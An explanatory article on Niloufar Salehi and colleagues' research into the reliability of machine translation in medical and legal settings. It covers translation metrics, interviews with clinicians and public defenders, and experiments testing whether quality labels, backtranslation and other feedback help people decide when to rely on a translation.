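# Niloufar Salehi on the reliability of machine translation and AI in high-stakes settings

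## Salehi's argument: a good average score does not tell a user which output to trust

Niloufar Salehi is a computer scientist and associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley's School of Information. She received her doctorate from Stanford in 2018 and works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design systems that suit them. Part of her research is on machine translation (MT), the translation of text or speech by software, and especially its use between doctors and patients. She did most of that work with other researchers. Nikita Mehandru and Samantha Robertson, both at Berkeley at the time, led several of the papers. Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's campus news site, reported that an award-winning 2023 experiment with physicians also had co-authors at Maryland and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).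 In 2024 Salehi co-founded Across AI, a startup working on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision) for corporate sales. Its founders described the company in CRN's *Startup Across AI Looks To Improve Agentic AI Tech For Business Workflows*. *Building with Purpose with Across AI's Nilou Salehi*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast In Her Ellement, introduced her as the company's co-CEO, with her Berkeley professorship on pause.

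People use MT to read foreign news or find their way in a strange city, but also in hospitals, immigration offices and police work. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest statement of Salehi and her co-authors' argument about these higher-stakes settings. It describes a 2017 case in which Facebook's built-in MT turned a Palestinian man's Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" and Israeli police arrested him. Facebook's system may well have had a respectable average score at the time, but the police needed to know whether this one translation was right. Salehi and her co-authors hold that designers should build and test reliability around that kind of decision.

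### How developers score a translation

Developers usually compare MT systems on a benchmark, a fixed test set with a scoring rule. The classic rule is BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. It requires a reference, meaning a human translation of the same sentence, and it measures how many runs of one, two, three and four words in the software's output also occur in the reference:

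BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ is the share of two-word runs that match, and so on. BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference, and equals 1 otherwise. Developers pool the counts over the whole test set, so each system gets one score.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the reference is "Stop taking the kidney medicine until you talk to your kidney doctor", and the output has "Keep" in place of "Stop". Eleven of the twelve words match, as do ten of the eleven pairs, nine of the ten triples and eight of the nine runs of four. The BLEU score is the fourth root of two thirds, about 0.90 out of a possible 1, although the instruction has the opposite meaning. A correct paraphrase, "Do not take your kidney pills before you have spoken with your kidney doctor", scores 0 on its own because it has no run of four words in common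 with the reference. Pooling over thousands of sentences evens out these errors in scoring, so BLEU can still be of some use for ranking systems, but it can be badly wrong about the individual sentences a patient receives.

Newer metrics compare meaning more than wording, but a doctor treating a patient cannot use any score that requires a reference, because a doctor who already had a human translation would not need the software.

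Quality estimation (QE) predicts how a human judge would rate a translation from the original and the output, without a reference translation. Supervised QE systems learn from translations that people have already rated. Backtranslation is a cruder check that anyone can do with a free app, by translating the output back into the original language and comparing the result with the original text. In *Quality Estimation via Backtranslation at the WMT 2022 Quality Estimation Task* (2022), Agrawal, Mehandru and colleagues, including Salehi, tried to use backtranslation for QE. Their software translated each output back automatically, and standard metrics scored how closely the result matched the original. Even the best version did substantially worse than supervised QE, although adding it to an existing QE score brought that score closer to human ratings.

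Agreement with human ratings is still a laboratory measure. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers had mostly tested QE "in vitro", outside any particular use, so they tested it with physicians who had a decision to make. The aim there is appropriate reliance, which means using an output when it is good enough for the purpose and setting it aside when it is not. Relying on a bad translation can give a patient a wrong instruction, which is the more frightening failure, but discarding a good one can leave the patient with no instructions in a language they read.

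### From the average to the sentence

Deng and colleagues note that much research on trust in machine learning has dealt with systems whose users know the subject or can at least fall back on general knowledge. A radiologist, for example, can look at the scan and overrule the software. But people mostly use MT because they are not fluent in one of the two languages, so they often cannot understand the output, "let alone how it was produced or whether it is correct". Putting a doctor in charge of the decision therefore does not safeguard the meaning of a Chinese sentence. General caution is not enough either. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), a study of lay users, draws on earlier work to argue that people do not understand how MT fails and also underrate the risks of translation itself, whether by a person or a machine.

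Users who cannot judge a translation themselves might look to the system's track record. But if a system translates 95 sentences in 100 correctly, a nurse about to hand over one sentence cannot tell from that figure whether it is one of the five mistranslations. The average is also measured on other people's sentences, and may not match the system's accuracy on the user's own, because performance differs between language pairs and between dialects. Deng and colleagues worry that users who move from a language with plentiful training data to one with little will trust the system just as much. Most scoring rules also penalize an error in a greeting about as much as an error in a dose.

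How well a translation reads is also a poor guide to whether it is accurate. MT researchers distinguish fluency, whether a translation reads naturally, from adequacy, whether it conveys the meaning of the original. Neural MT, which became the dominant type in the 2010s, is especially good at fluency. Deng and colleagues cite a pilot study by Marianna Martindale and Marine Carpuat in which fluent but inadequate translations did not reduce users' trust. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025), a paper on lay users of MT, extends the concern to large language models, which still sound confident when they are wrong.

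Salehi's recurring example comes from a 2019 study in which Elaine Khoong and colleagues at UCSF used Google Translate on emergency-department discharge instructions, the written directions patients take home. Most of the translations were acceptable. But one instruction told the patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they could speak with their kidney doctor, and the Chinese translation meant "keep taking kidney medicine" until then. In clinical English "hold" means pause, but in ordinary English it can mean keep, which may explain the error. The doctor cannot read the Chinese, and the patient who can read it has no reason to doubt it, because it is a sensible instruction for a hospital to give.

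The same study included a warning about symptoms whose Chinese version, according to Kurtzman's account for UCSF, began "If you pass, vomiting, bloody diarrhea". The researchers judged this error clinically significant but not life-threatening, and Khoong blamed the complicated English sentence. A patient who reads something that garbled has at least a clue that they should ask again. The kidney instruction was more dangerous and contained no such clue.

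On this view, improving the systems does not straightforwardly help. Better translations give users more good experiences, so they trust the software more, but some rare errors remain. Deng and colleagues add that developers who read reports of excellent performance may see little need to warn anyone.

### Five challenges, and how far they reach beyond translation

Deng and colleagues divide the difficulty into five challenges. They write about machine translation throughout, but only parts of the list depend on having two languages.

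| Challenge | Reach |
|---|---|
| Users lack the intuition and expertise to judge quality | Most acute in MT, where users often cannot read the output |
| Quality is nuanced and depends on context | Partly MT: the notion of a faithful translation is its own, but other open-ended text also lacks a single right answer |
| Rare and subtle errors can do great harm | AI generally; the gap between well-served and poorly served languages belongs to language technology |
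| Realistic studies are hard to carry out | AI generally |
| Users, tasks and settings vary enormously | General-purpose AI; language pairs and dialects add to it in MT |

Designers have tried to meet the first challenge by showing users extra information on the screen. Backtranslation is the usual choice, but Deng and colleagues are wary of it, citing work by Vilém Zouhar and colleagues in which it raised users' trust without helping them spot or improve poor translations. Other researchers have shown users two alternative translations, highlighted key words or added a numerical rating. Some of these aids made people feel that they understood more, but the laboratory studies left open whether they did. An aid that raises confidence in right and wrong translations alike would make things worse.

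The second challenge is defining a "good" translation. A sentence may have many acceptable translations, or none that captures it. An error that is funny among friends can be rude in a letter. A pharmacist needs the exact term, whereas a traveller may need only the gist. Even a very accurate single quality score would therefore not settle whether to rely on a translation, because how good it needs to be depends on its purpose.

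The people with the most to gain from trustworthy MT are often the hardest to study. When Daniel Liebling and colleagues interviewed migrants in India about their use of MT, some women would not take part without their husbands' presence or permission, and the sample skewed towards men. A researcher on the 2022 paper had planned to observe volunteers at COVID testing sites who used MT with local immigrants, but the team changed the design because it would have burdened people who were already overworked.

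The fifth challenge, which shaped the research programme, is that Google Translate serves a tourist checking into a hotel and a surgeon seeking consent through the same text box, and its users range from people who partly know the other language to people who don't know it at all. Deng and colleagues respond by picking one setting, finding out how people there already cope, and designing for them. They began by interviewing 20 clinicians. Their proposals include systems adapted to medical language, fixed phrases for routine exchanges, training for users and independent evaluation. Carpuat, a Maryland computer scientist who works with Salehi, has moved in a similar direction. In *A Human-Centered Approach to Trustworthy Machine Translation*, Carpuat (2025) asks how to help people rely on MT appropriately when they do not understand one of the languages. The University of Maryland's abstract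 of the talk describes a shift from scoring translations towards feedback on the consequences of errors.

### Systems that fail unpredictably

In her talks, Salehi makes the claim about AI in general. In *Designing Reliable Human-AI Interactions*, a lecture at the University of Maryland, Salehi (2024) asks how users can trust a system "that fails in unpredictable ways". She repeats the question in the same words in a 2025 talk of the same name, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. She gives three reasons why it is hard to advise users when to rely on such a system.

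One reason is the range of outputs. A hospital can measure both kinds of error made by a model that sorts scans into two classes, but nobody can list all the ways a model that writes text can be wrong. Another is that the boundary between what the model gets right and what it gets wrong is what she calls "highly stochastic", meaning that it has a large element of chance. If a tool failed only on long sentences, users would soon learn to write short ones, but there is no such rule to learn for a system that translates one instruction well and reverses the meaning of the next. Her last reason is that automated explanations may also be incorrect. This seems the most awkward for designers, because explanation is a standard remedy for opaque software, and a user who cannot check the answer may be no more able to check the explanation.

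The 2024 talk therefore has the modest practical aim of helping users gauge reliability and recover from errors that get through. *Designing for Reliability in Algorithmic Systems* (Robertson, 2023), a doctoral thesis whose committee Salehi co-chaired, has the same two aims. Salehi's second case in the talks is the algorithms that assign pupils to public schools. Reliance on these algorithms depends less on checking an output than on whether the system respects the community's values.

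She has since applied the point to agents. In an interview for SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are practical. Reliability is another matter* (2024), she traced her interest in making them reliable to translation errors in emergency rooms, including the one about kidney medicine. She said business software used to show the same thing from one day to the next, but once systems become stochastic "reliability is a huge issue". Unlike her remedy for doctors, the one she offered here was a lasting memory that agents share, so that they do not have to work through the same problem again. Across AI was developing such a memory, so she had a commercial stake in that diagnosis. Agents have become much more capable since 2024, and the article's expectation that they would stay confined to a narrow set of business processes for some years already looks dated. A shared memory might make an agent more consistent,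 but it would not help a user tell whether a consistent answer is right.

### Will better models make the problem disappear?

The most serious objection to this argument is that the models will improve. "Hold" is ambiguous only out of context, and a model given the whole discharge sheet ought to translate it in the sense of "pause". If dangerous errors became rare enough, MT would be safer than what many patients get now, which in a poorly funded clinic may be no interpreter. Warnings and extra checks could then do net harm by discouraging people from using good translations.

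Users who cannot read MT output already catch few errors, so trusting it more would not make them much less vigilant. This weakens the objection that greater trust will cancel the gain from better translation. But greater trust can change how often they use MT, and for what. Suppose doctors translate 100 risky instructions by machine and 10 contain a serious error. Halving the error rate while tripling the use would produce 15 serious errors. Whether that is worse depends on what the extra 200 translations replaced. Patients have probably lost if the translations replaced a professional interpreter, but may well have gained if they replaced English that the patients could not read.

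Salehi's argument leaves open that the objection could succeed if errors were rare enough. The dispute depends on evidence about how often current systems still make dangerous mistakes, particularly in languages with little training data, and about what people do with translations they cannot check.

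## Surveys and interviews on how people judge AI outputs they cannot check

In August 2020, Robertson, Deng and colleagues, a team mostly from Berkeley and Google, surveyed regular MT users about how they decide when to believe a translation (*Three Directions for the Design of Human-Centered Machine Translation*, 2021). They collected 267 responses to an English questionnaire shared through their own social media accounts, and analysed the 119 from people who needed translation at least several times a month and used MT at least half the time.

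Of the 119 people, 93% had encountered poor translations in at least one setting, and social media was a particular problem. That figure is the share of people who had ever noticed a bad translation, not an error rate, and they could not report the ones they missed.

### How frequent users check a translation

Respondents liked to ask someone who knew the language well, but people often turn to MT because no such person is around. Respondents who knew some of the target language could guess what a clumsy translation meant, while those who knew only the source language could reword the original and try again. Others used backtranslation, compared several MT tools, or looked words up in dictionaries and search engines. These checks take time, and most happen outside the translation app.

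Some people did not check translations when little was at stake. One respondent asked a proficient speaker to verify translations for work but not those on social media. The survey cannot show whether any of these habits worked, because the researchers did not compare respondents' judgments with the actual quality of the translations.

The participants also had advantages that many MT users lack. Their median age was 29, and students, researchers and software engineers were the largest groups. Most knew English well, and together they had some command of 49 languages. A migrant who speaks one language and has little experience with software would probably find it harder to check a translation.

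### Warnings before and after translation

The researchers drew three aims for designers from the survey: help users write text that translates well, help them make sense of the translation, and adapt the help to the situation. They explored these aims with TranslatorBot, a prototype chatbot that translates messages between two people writing in different languages.

Before translating, TranslatorBot warns the writer if a message is very long, or if some of its words change when software translates them into a language it handles well and back. It also uses Google Search's "Did you mean" suggestions to catch typing errors. In a trial conversation, two of the researchers played a pharmacist and a customer, one writing in Farsi and the other in Mandarin. A small typo changed the meaning of a Farsi message. A Farsi reader might have guessed the intended word from the context, but a Mandarin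 reader would have seen only a puzzling translation. The bot privately offered the writer a correction before translating.

After translating, TranslatorBot warns users if a word's literal translation is missing from the output, if the sentiment of the original and the translation seems to differ, or if a quality estimation model predicts poor quality. Users can also ask for a backtranslation. These signals are indirect. The sentiment check would probably miss the reversed kidney instruction, for example, because telling a patient to keep taking a medicine is about as neutral in tone as telling them to stop. Asking the user whether "hold" meant pause or keep would suit that error better. Robertson and colleagues suggest such clarifying questions for ambiguous text, but only as a future feature. They mention pilot tests of TranslatorBot without giving results, so the survey is stronger evidence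 that users need help than that TranslatorBot is a good way to provide it.

A chapter of Robertson's thesis, written with Mark Díaz, gives some reason to doubt that users can simply learn to write text that machines translate well. Nineteen pairs role-played conversations about jobs and housing through Google Translate, with one person writing in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo. Many participants knew that idioms translate badly but used them anyway. One participant, playing a client who needed a building cleaned, kept simplifying the request until it became a blunt order.

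When a translation confused participants, they most often ignored the confusing part. They also missed errors altogether. A participant playing a parent wrote that a child had a cashew allergy and asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies and epi pen training. The Igbo speaker playing the nanny thought the translation meant that the child was stubborn, and replied that he could handle them. The parent accepted this as an answer about the allergy. In the interview afterwards, the nanny began by saying, "I understood everything".

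### What clinicians do when they cannot get an interpreter

Hospitals have professional medical interpreters, who are a better option than machine translation, so clinicians' use of machine translation depends partly on how hard it is to get an interpreter. For *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings* (2022), Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi interviewed 20 physicians, surgeons, nurses and midwives in the United States for 20 to 45 minutes each. Eight worked in family medicine and seven in obstetrics and gynaecology. The researchers used snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others, so the group may share habits that other clinicians do not.

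Clinicians used Google Translate mainly because they were short of time or had no interpreter. A nephrologist thought it was not worth calling one for a question or two. Many said an interpreter could double the length of a visit. A family doctor recalled waiting on hold for 15 minutes at six in the morning for someone who spoke a rare language, then using Google Translate out of "sheer desperation".

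Interpreters also had drawbacks. An obstetrician who understood Spanish sometimes had to correct them, and she worried about what they told patients in languages she did not know. One Russian-speaking patient, diagnosed with HIV during pregnancy, did not want an interpreter to find out, and her doctor could not explain the treatment she and her baby would receive. Translation software might have helped by giving her more privacy, apart from any savings in time or money.

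The clinicians considered an interpreter mandatory when a patient had to consent to surgery, partly because they expected to be blamed for a mistranslation. "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate", the nephrologist said. They were more willing to use Google Translate to take a medical history or ask about pain and nausea, where they saw less legal risk.

However, legal risk is a poor guide to clinical risk. A mistake about a drug allergy in a patient's history could be as dangerous as a mistake about an operation. Some clinicians also gave patients machine-translated discharge instructions, the kind of text in which the kidney-medicine error occurred.

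The interviews make it hard to tell how common any of this was. Mehandru and colleagues report that 19 of the 20 interviewees used Google Translate to check medical words in a language they partly knew, but also that only "a handful" had used translation systems, specifically Google Translate, before. The smaller number may refer to translating whole conversations, but the paper does not explain the difference. Deng and colleagues, using the same interviews, say only that "some" clinicians limited their use to languages they partly knew. They quote a surgeon who used the tool in Spanish but avoided it in languages where she could not tell whether the translation was right. This is a form of appropriate reliance, but it does not help a clinician whose patient speaks a language nobody on the ward knows.

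### Four tactics, mostly learned with interpreters

Clinicians described four ways to make communication more reliable. They rephrased medical terms in plain words for both interpreters and software, used backtranslation, watched for non-verbal cues, and asked patients to repeat or show what they had understood (teach-back).

Much of this practice came from working with human interpreters. One obstetrician asked the interpreter to repeat back, every two or three sentences, what they had told the patient. Another became suspicious if her short sentence turned into two minutes of interpretation, or if a patient did not react to bad news. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025), a research review, lists backtranslation among the workarounds that clinicians use with MT, but the examples of backtranslation in the 2022 interviews involve a human interpreter.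 An interpreter can explain a choice of words or admit to a misunderstanding, whereas software only produces another translation, which may introduce an error or hide one. Later experiments tested machine backtranslation directly.

Doctors and patients without a shared language could communicate non-verbally when nothing else was available. A family doctor with no interpreter for Marshallese mimed and drew pictures, then had patients mime or draw what they had understood. Patients no longer have these cues once they take written instructions home.

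Clinicians said that some patients told a doctor they understood and then told a nurse they were unsure. Teach-back demands more than asking patients whether they understand, because they have to describe the plan rather than just say yes. But if MT also translates the patient's answer, a second error could hide the first, and the cashew conversation shows how easily a plausible reply can be mistaken for understanding. When an answer is wrong, the clinician still has to work out whether the translation failed or the medical idea was unfamiliar.

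### Proposals for a medical translator

Mehandru and colleagues use these practices to argue for a different idea of what translation software is for. They contrast two models of communication. In the monological model, meaning comes from the speaker's intention, and communication transfers it to the listener. In the dialogical model, speaker and listener produce both meaning and misunderstanding together. An MT system built on the monological model turns one text into another, and developers can score the result against a reference translation. On the dialogical model, what matters is whether doctor and patient have reached the same understanding. To check this for the kidney instruction, the doctor might ask what the patient will do with the pills that evening.

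Designers could therefore build teach-back and clarifying questions into the software. This is difficult because MT may translate the same phrase differently in each direction, so that a patient's question about "that medicine" no longer matches the doctor's earlier words.

The researchers also propose combining neural MT with phrases that professionals have already translated. Medical histories and common symptoms are fairly standard topics, so these phrases could cover part of a conversation and neural MT could handle the rest. The screen would show which parts a professional had translated.

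Neural MT normally produces its most likely translation even when that translation is poor. Mehandru and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings, giving no translation is often better than giving a wrong one. This is persuasive if the clinician can then reach an interpreter, but if not, refusing to translate may leave doctor and patient with only gestures. Robertson and colleagues had already noted that a poor translation can be better than nothing for people who depend on MT every day. A refusal would be more useful if the software offered a verified phrase instead.

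Robertson later tried the combined approach in Cephalo, a prototype for translating discharge instructions. It can match a sentence to one of 163 templates, or produce a freer translation with a neural model that draws on a store of existing translations. Physicians on the project compared the templates with 25 real sets of instructions. For 60% of the sentences, a template conveyed all or most of the meaning. But in 31% of cases, a patient who received only the best available template could have suffered clinically significant harm.

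Robertson then asked 18 volunteers who could not read German to edit English instructions for translation into German. Seventeen preferred the templates to the freer method. Editing a passage of only four or five sentences took an average of 6.5 minutes with ordinary MT and 13.8 minutes with Cephalo. Most of the volunteers were students and none were clinicians. Practised medical staff would probably be faster, but a doctor too busy to call an interpreter may still not have time to use Cephalo.

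The clinicians in the 2022 study repeatedly said they wanted a hospital board or medical society to vet any translation tool. Mehandru and colleagues call for randomized controlled trials as well as endorsement. Such a trial could randomly assign patients to care with or without the tool and compare their health afterwards. Accuracy tests would come first, but an accurate translation may do little for a patient's health if the patient cannot follow it. Randomized trials are the usual standard for drugs, but they are a heavy requirement for software that changes quickly. The researchers also warn that introducing a new tool could take staff time away from patients with limited English, especially in clinics where staff have little time to spare.

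### Forensic software that defence lawyers cannot inspect

Public defenders, who represent people unable to afford a lawyer, face a related problem, made worse because police, prosecutors and software companies hold much of the information they need. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), Jin and Salehi interviewed 17 people in US public defence between December 2022 and August 2023. Thirteen were public defenders, and the rest were technical or legal specialists who worked with them. The interviews were about computational forensic software, such as facial recognition, gunshot detection and probabilistic genotyping, which analyses DNA mixtures from several people.

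The first difficulty is finding out that police used facial recognition. They may run a photograph through the software, put the suggested suspect in a photo array and ask a witness to pick someone out. The prosecution then presents the witness's identification and describes the software as merely an investigative lead. Because the match is not trial evidence, the defence usually has no hearing at which to challenge it.

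Even when defenders knew about the software, companies sometimes refused to disclose how it worked, calling that a trade secret. In other cases the information did not exist, as when one specialist asked for records of software bugs and learned that the company had no such records. One defender had seen no tests of a widely used gunshot detector in big cities, where tall buildings and traffic might affect it. As with MT benchmarks, good results in other settings may not hold there.

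Probabilistic genotyping adds a mathematical difficulty. The software reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

Here E is the DNA evidence. H₁ might be that the defendant and two unknown people left the DNA, and H₂ that three unknown people did. A ratio of one million means the evidence is a million times more probable under H₁ than under H₂. It does not mean the odds are a million to one that the defendant left DNA, because those odds also depend on the other evidence in the case.

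The ratio also depends on which hypotheses the laboratory compares. Close relatives share much of their DNA, so putting the defendant's brother in H₂ could produce a much smaller ratio. Participants said laboratories typically tested the prosecution's hypotheses. Defenders could ask for another run, but some laboratories told prosecutors when they did, which could reveal the defence's strategy.

Even a defender with good reason for doubt had to persuade a judge or jury. Participants said many people saw machines as objective and DNA as conclusive, partly because of television. They thought some judges deferred to police and prosecutors, and that jurors mistook a huge likelihood ratio for certainty.

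Expert witnesses could help, but they were hard to find. Many people with the right knowledge worked for the government or the software companies, and independent experts were overworked. In one jurisdiction, experts weren't paid until the end of a case. A defender whose office had its own experts called the difference "night and day", but most offices could not afford their own.

A successful challenge could also end before anyone learned whether the software was reliable. Participants described prosecutors withdrawing the evidence or offering a better plea deal once the defence came close to examining it. Defenders had a duty to take the best result for their client, although this left them with less to use in the next case.

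Jin and Salehi ask for independent evaluations before police or laboratories use such software in criminal cases. They want defenders to help design the tests, which should resemble real casework, including local geography for gunshot detectors and local populations for DNA software. The results should include more than overall accuracy, such as how often a method is inconclusive. Jin and Salehi also want researchers to study how jurors understand error rates when the two sides dispute what counts as an error. In facial recognition, one side might count a search as successful if the right person appears anywhere in the top ten results, while the other points to the nine wrong people on the list.

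Better evaluations would not be enough, because an error rate does not help a lawyer who does not know that police used the software. Jin and Salehi therefore want policies to cover investigative uses as well as trial evidence. They did not interview judges, jurors, prosecutors, laboratory staff, developers or defendants, so the claims about what jurors believe are defenders' impressions.

### What interviewees could not report

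Interviews can uncover practices and needs that a benchmark would miss, such as that clinicians call an interpreter when a patient has to sign something, or that defenders may avoid requesting a test because the prosecution could hear of it. But clinicians cannot recall mistranslations that nobody caught, so their accounts cannot supply an error rate. Their confidence in teach-back or backtranslation also does not show that either one catches errors. To test this, researchers need to know which translations are wrong and see whether people using the tactic notice.

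Mehandru and colleagues did not interview patients, and they say that much of the research on medical machine translation has favoured clinicians' views over patients'. Clinicians could describe how they checked that a patient had understood, but not what the patient did with the instructions at home.

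## Experiments on whether feedback helps people decide when to rely on a translation

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested whether feedback helps people catch bad translations. They gave 65 physicians who knew no Chinese a set of translations whose errors the researchers already knew. For each one, the physicians decided whether they would give the Chinese text to a patient who reads only Chinese. They also rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 5.

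### The physician experiment

The 28 sentences came from six discharge instructions that UCSF staff wrote between 2016 and 2021. The researchers chose them partly because the English was complex or contained words with several meanings, then translated them with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation was adequate and rated its clinical risk on five levels, from insignificant to life-threatening. They worked independently, then met the lead author to settle disagreements about risk. They judged 15 translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and found at least moderate clinical risk in nine.

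All 65 physicians first judged the sentences without help, as a baseline. Then 30 physicians judged the same sentences again with a quality estimation label, and the other 35 did so with a backtranslation from Google Translate. One sentence told a patient that they had lost consciousness "after getting an IV placed". Its backtranslation was "after the vein injection", and the physician had to guess whether the odd wording was in the Chinese or came from translating it back into English.

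The QE labels came from COMET-QE, software that scores a translation between −1 and 1. Few physicians would know how to interpret a score of 0.09, so the researchers converted the scores into three labels. To set the cut-offs, they used a bilingual physician's judgments of accuracy and possible harm for 125 sentences from simulated doctor–patient conversations. Translations that scored above 0.101 got a label describing the meaning as "consistent with the source". Those between 0.072 and 0.101 got the label "retains most of the meaning", and those below 0.072 got a warning that significant parts were missing.

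### Confidence-weighted accuracy

The researchers scored physicians by confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA), which rewards people for being right and penalizes them most for being wrong with confidence:

CWA = (1/S) × Σ (sign × c/5)

Here S is the number of sentences and c is the physician's confidence in each decision. The sign is +1 if the physician gives an adequate translation or withholds an inadequate one, and −1 if the decision is wrong. A right decision at confidence 4 scores +0.8 and a wrong one at confidence 5 scores −1, so a physician with only those two decisions would average −0.1. Multiplying by 100 gives a scale from −100 to 100.

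On that scale, physicians with QE labels averaged 19.6, compared with 11.2 at baseline. Those with backtranslations averaged 8.6, compared with 7.9 at baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mehandru and colleagues conclude that QE improved appropriate reliance and backtranslation did not.

Some or all of the gain in score with QE could have come from greater confidence rather than better decisions, a possibility the paper does not discuss. Under the scoring formula, a physician who is right on 17 of the 28 sentences scores 12.9 if their confidence is always 3, and 21.4 if it is always 5.

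CWA also doesn't account for harm. By the same arithmetic, a physician who gave patients every translation with full confidence, including all nine risky ones, would score 7.1, about the same as the backtranslation group. Salehi and her co-authors criticize average translation scores for the same weakness.

### The result reversed for dangerous errors

When the researchers looked only at the riskier translations, backtranslation did much better than QE. They published results for seven sentences:

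| Instruction | Clinical risk | Right decisions with backtranslation | Right decisions with QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| No alcohol or driving with a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
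| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

On the antibiotic instruction, nearly half the physicians shown a QE label would have given the patient a translation that the bilingual physicians considered highly risky. Backtranslation did not always prevent such mistakes either, as the last row shows.

The labels themselves explain much of the difference:

| QE label | Adequate | Inadequate | Moderate risk or worse |
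|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the source | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Retains most of the meaning | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Misses significant parts | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Of the nine risky translations, two got the best label, only two got the worst, and five, including both high-risk ones, got the middle label, "Retains most of the meaning." Half of the translations with that middle label were risky, although it sounds like a passing grade. A discharge instruction that retains most of its meaning may still be missing the dose.

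The wording may therefore have done as much harm as the software. If physicians had used only the translations with the best label, they would have made the right decision on 19 of the 28 sentences and given patients two risky translations. Mehandru and colleagues did not test other wording, but "have a bilingual colleague check this" might have worked better for the middle label.

### Did backtranslation just make physicians more cautious?

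The backtranslation group did better than the QE group on inadequate translations but worse on adequate ones, so they may just have rejected more translations overall. Clumsy English in the backtranslations, such as "the vein injection", could have led them to withhold good Chinese translations. They did not reject everything, since doing that with full confidence would score −7.1. But catching more errors does not in itself show that they were better at telling good translations from bad, because anyone who rejects every translation will catch every error. A fairer test would compare how many bad translations each group caught when both rejected good ones at the same rate.

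For each dangerous translation caught, a physician inclined to reject would also discard more good ones in ordinary use than in the experiment. The researchers deliberately chose difficult sentences, so about a third carried at least a moderate risk, more than in a normal set of instructions.

The order of the rounds is another problem. Everyone did the baseline first and then saw the same sentences again, and no group had a second round without help, so some of the improvement with QE could have come from seeing the sentences twice. The backtranslation group also saw them twice and barely improved, so practice is probably not the main explanation, unless backtranslation made some decisions worse and offset the benefit of practice.

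The researchers also told physicians to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, and to ignore lawsuits and regulations. This made the Chinese text only a reminder, so physicians may have been more willing to give it to the patient than they would be on a ward with no interpreter. The physicians could not reword the English or ask for help. The experiment covered one language pair and one translation system, and with only nine risky translations, a few unusual sentences could have had a large effect on the results.

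Even so, the gaps on the riskier sentences are too large to dismiss. The experiment gives good evidence that a reassuring QE label can lead physicians to use dangerous translations, and weaker evidence that backtranslation improves their judgment.

Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids but did not test this. When they asked the physicians afterwards what feedback they wanted, the most popular requests included a simple verdict on whether the translation was correct and an explanation of where the errors were.

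### Four kinds of feedback compared

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested feedback that pointed to errors alongside other kinds. Salehi was not an author, but Carpuat worked on both experiments. The researchers recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and excluded one who failed the attention checks. Participants imagined that they wanted to pass official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They judged 20 translations, of which bilingual annotators considered half safe to share and half in need of review. For each one, they made a decision without help and then decided again with one of four kinds of feedback:

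- Error highlights marked suspect words in the Spanish.
- A language model's explanation assessed the translation in one or two sentences.
- A backtranslation put the Spanish back into English.
- A question table listed questions about the English text, with one set of answers from the original and another from the backtranslation. Colours showed whether the answers matched.

Each kind of feedback went to 18 people, who made 360 decisions in all. The last two columns count the decisions they changed after seeing the feedback.

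| Feedback | Accuracy before and after | CWA before and after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% → 64.7% | 15.6 → 23.9 | 52 | 36 |
| Model explanation | 63.4% → 69.3% | 23.2 → 35.3 | 69 | 48 |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% → 71.6% | 18.8 → 38.8 | 68 | 26 |
| Question table | 65.9% → 76.5% | 28.2 → 48.8 | 68 | 28 |

Every aid except error highlights produced a statistically significant improvement in both measures. The explanations led participants to correct about as many wrong decisions as backtranslation did, but also to abandon nearly twice as many right ones. Participants still rated the two equally helpful.

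Ki and colleagues recommend the question table most strongly because the people who used it finished with the highest scores. However, those people also started with the highest scores, and their gain was almost the same as that of the people who used backtranslation. The two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. Half the table's answers come from a backtranslation, so the table can miss any error that the backtranslation hides. Its advantage may be that it directs the reader to particular facts.

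The highlights were close to what the physicians had asked for, but they were on Spanish words that the participants could not read. One participant complained that knowing a word was wrong was useless without knowing what it meant.

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) found highlights more useful. Its 45 participants saw English translations of spoken French and decided which sentences to send to a professional translator, giving up points to do so. Most were proficient in English, so they could read the highlighted words. The highlights helped them make better choices, but also encouraged them to rely too much on the marks and learn less about the system's weaknesses. The software that produced the highlights could also compare the translation with a correct English version, which an ordinary user's app would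 not have.

### Why backtranslation did better in 2025

Backtranslation raised CWA by 20 points in the 2025 experiment and by less than one point in the 2023 experiment. In 2025, the backtranslation group's accuracy rose from 51% to 62% on unsafe translations and from 69% to about 81% on safe ones, calculated from the counts that Ki and colleagues published. Because accuracy rose on both, backtranslation did not just make people more cautious.

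The most likely reason is that the errors were of different kinds. Ki and colleagues started with good human translations into Spanish and used versions with artificial changes, such as an altered or missing detail. Google Translate then translated mostly clean text back into English, so an important difference stood out. The physicians saw real machine translations of difficult medical sentences, which the same system translated back. More of the differences they noticed could have been harmless awkward wording, and the system may have undone some of its own mistakes.

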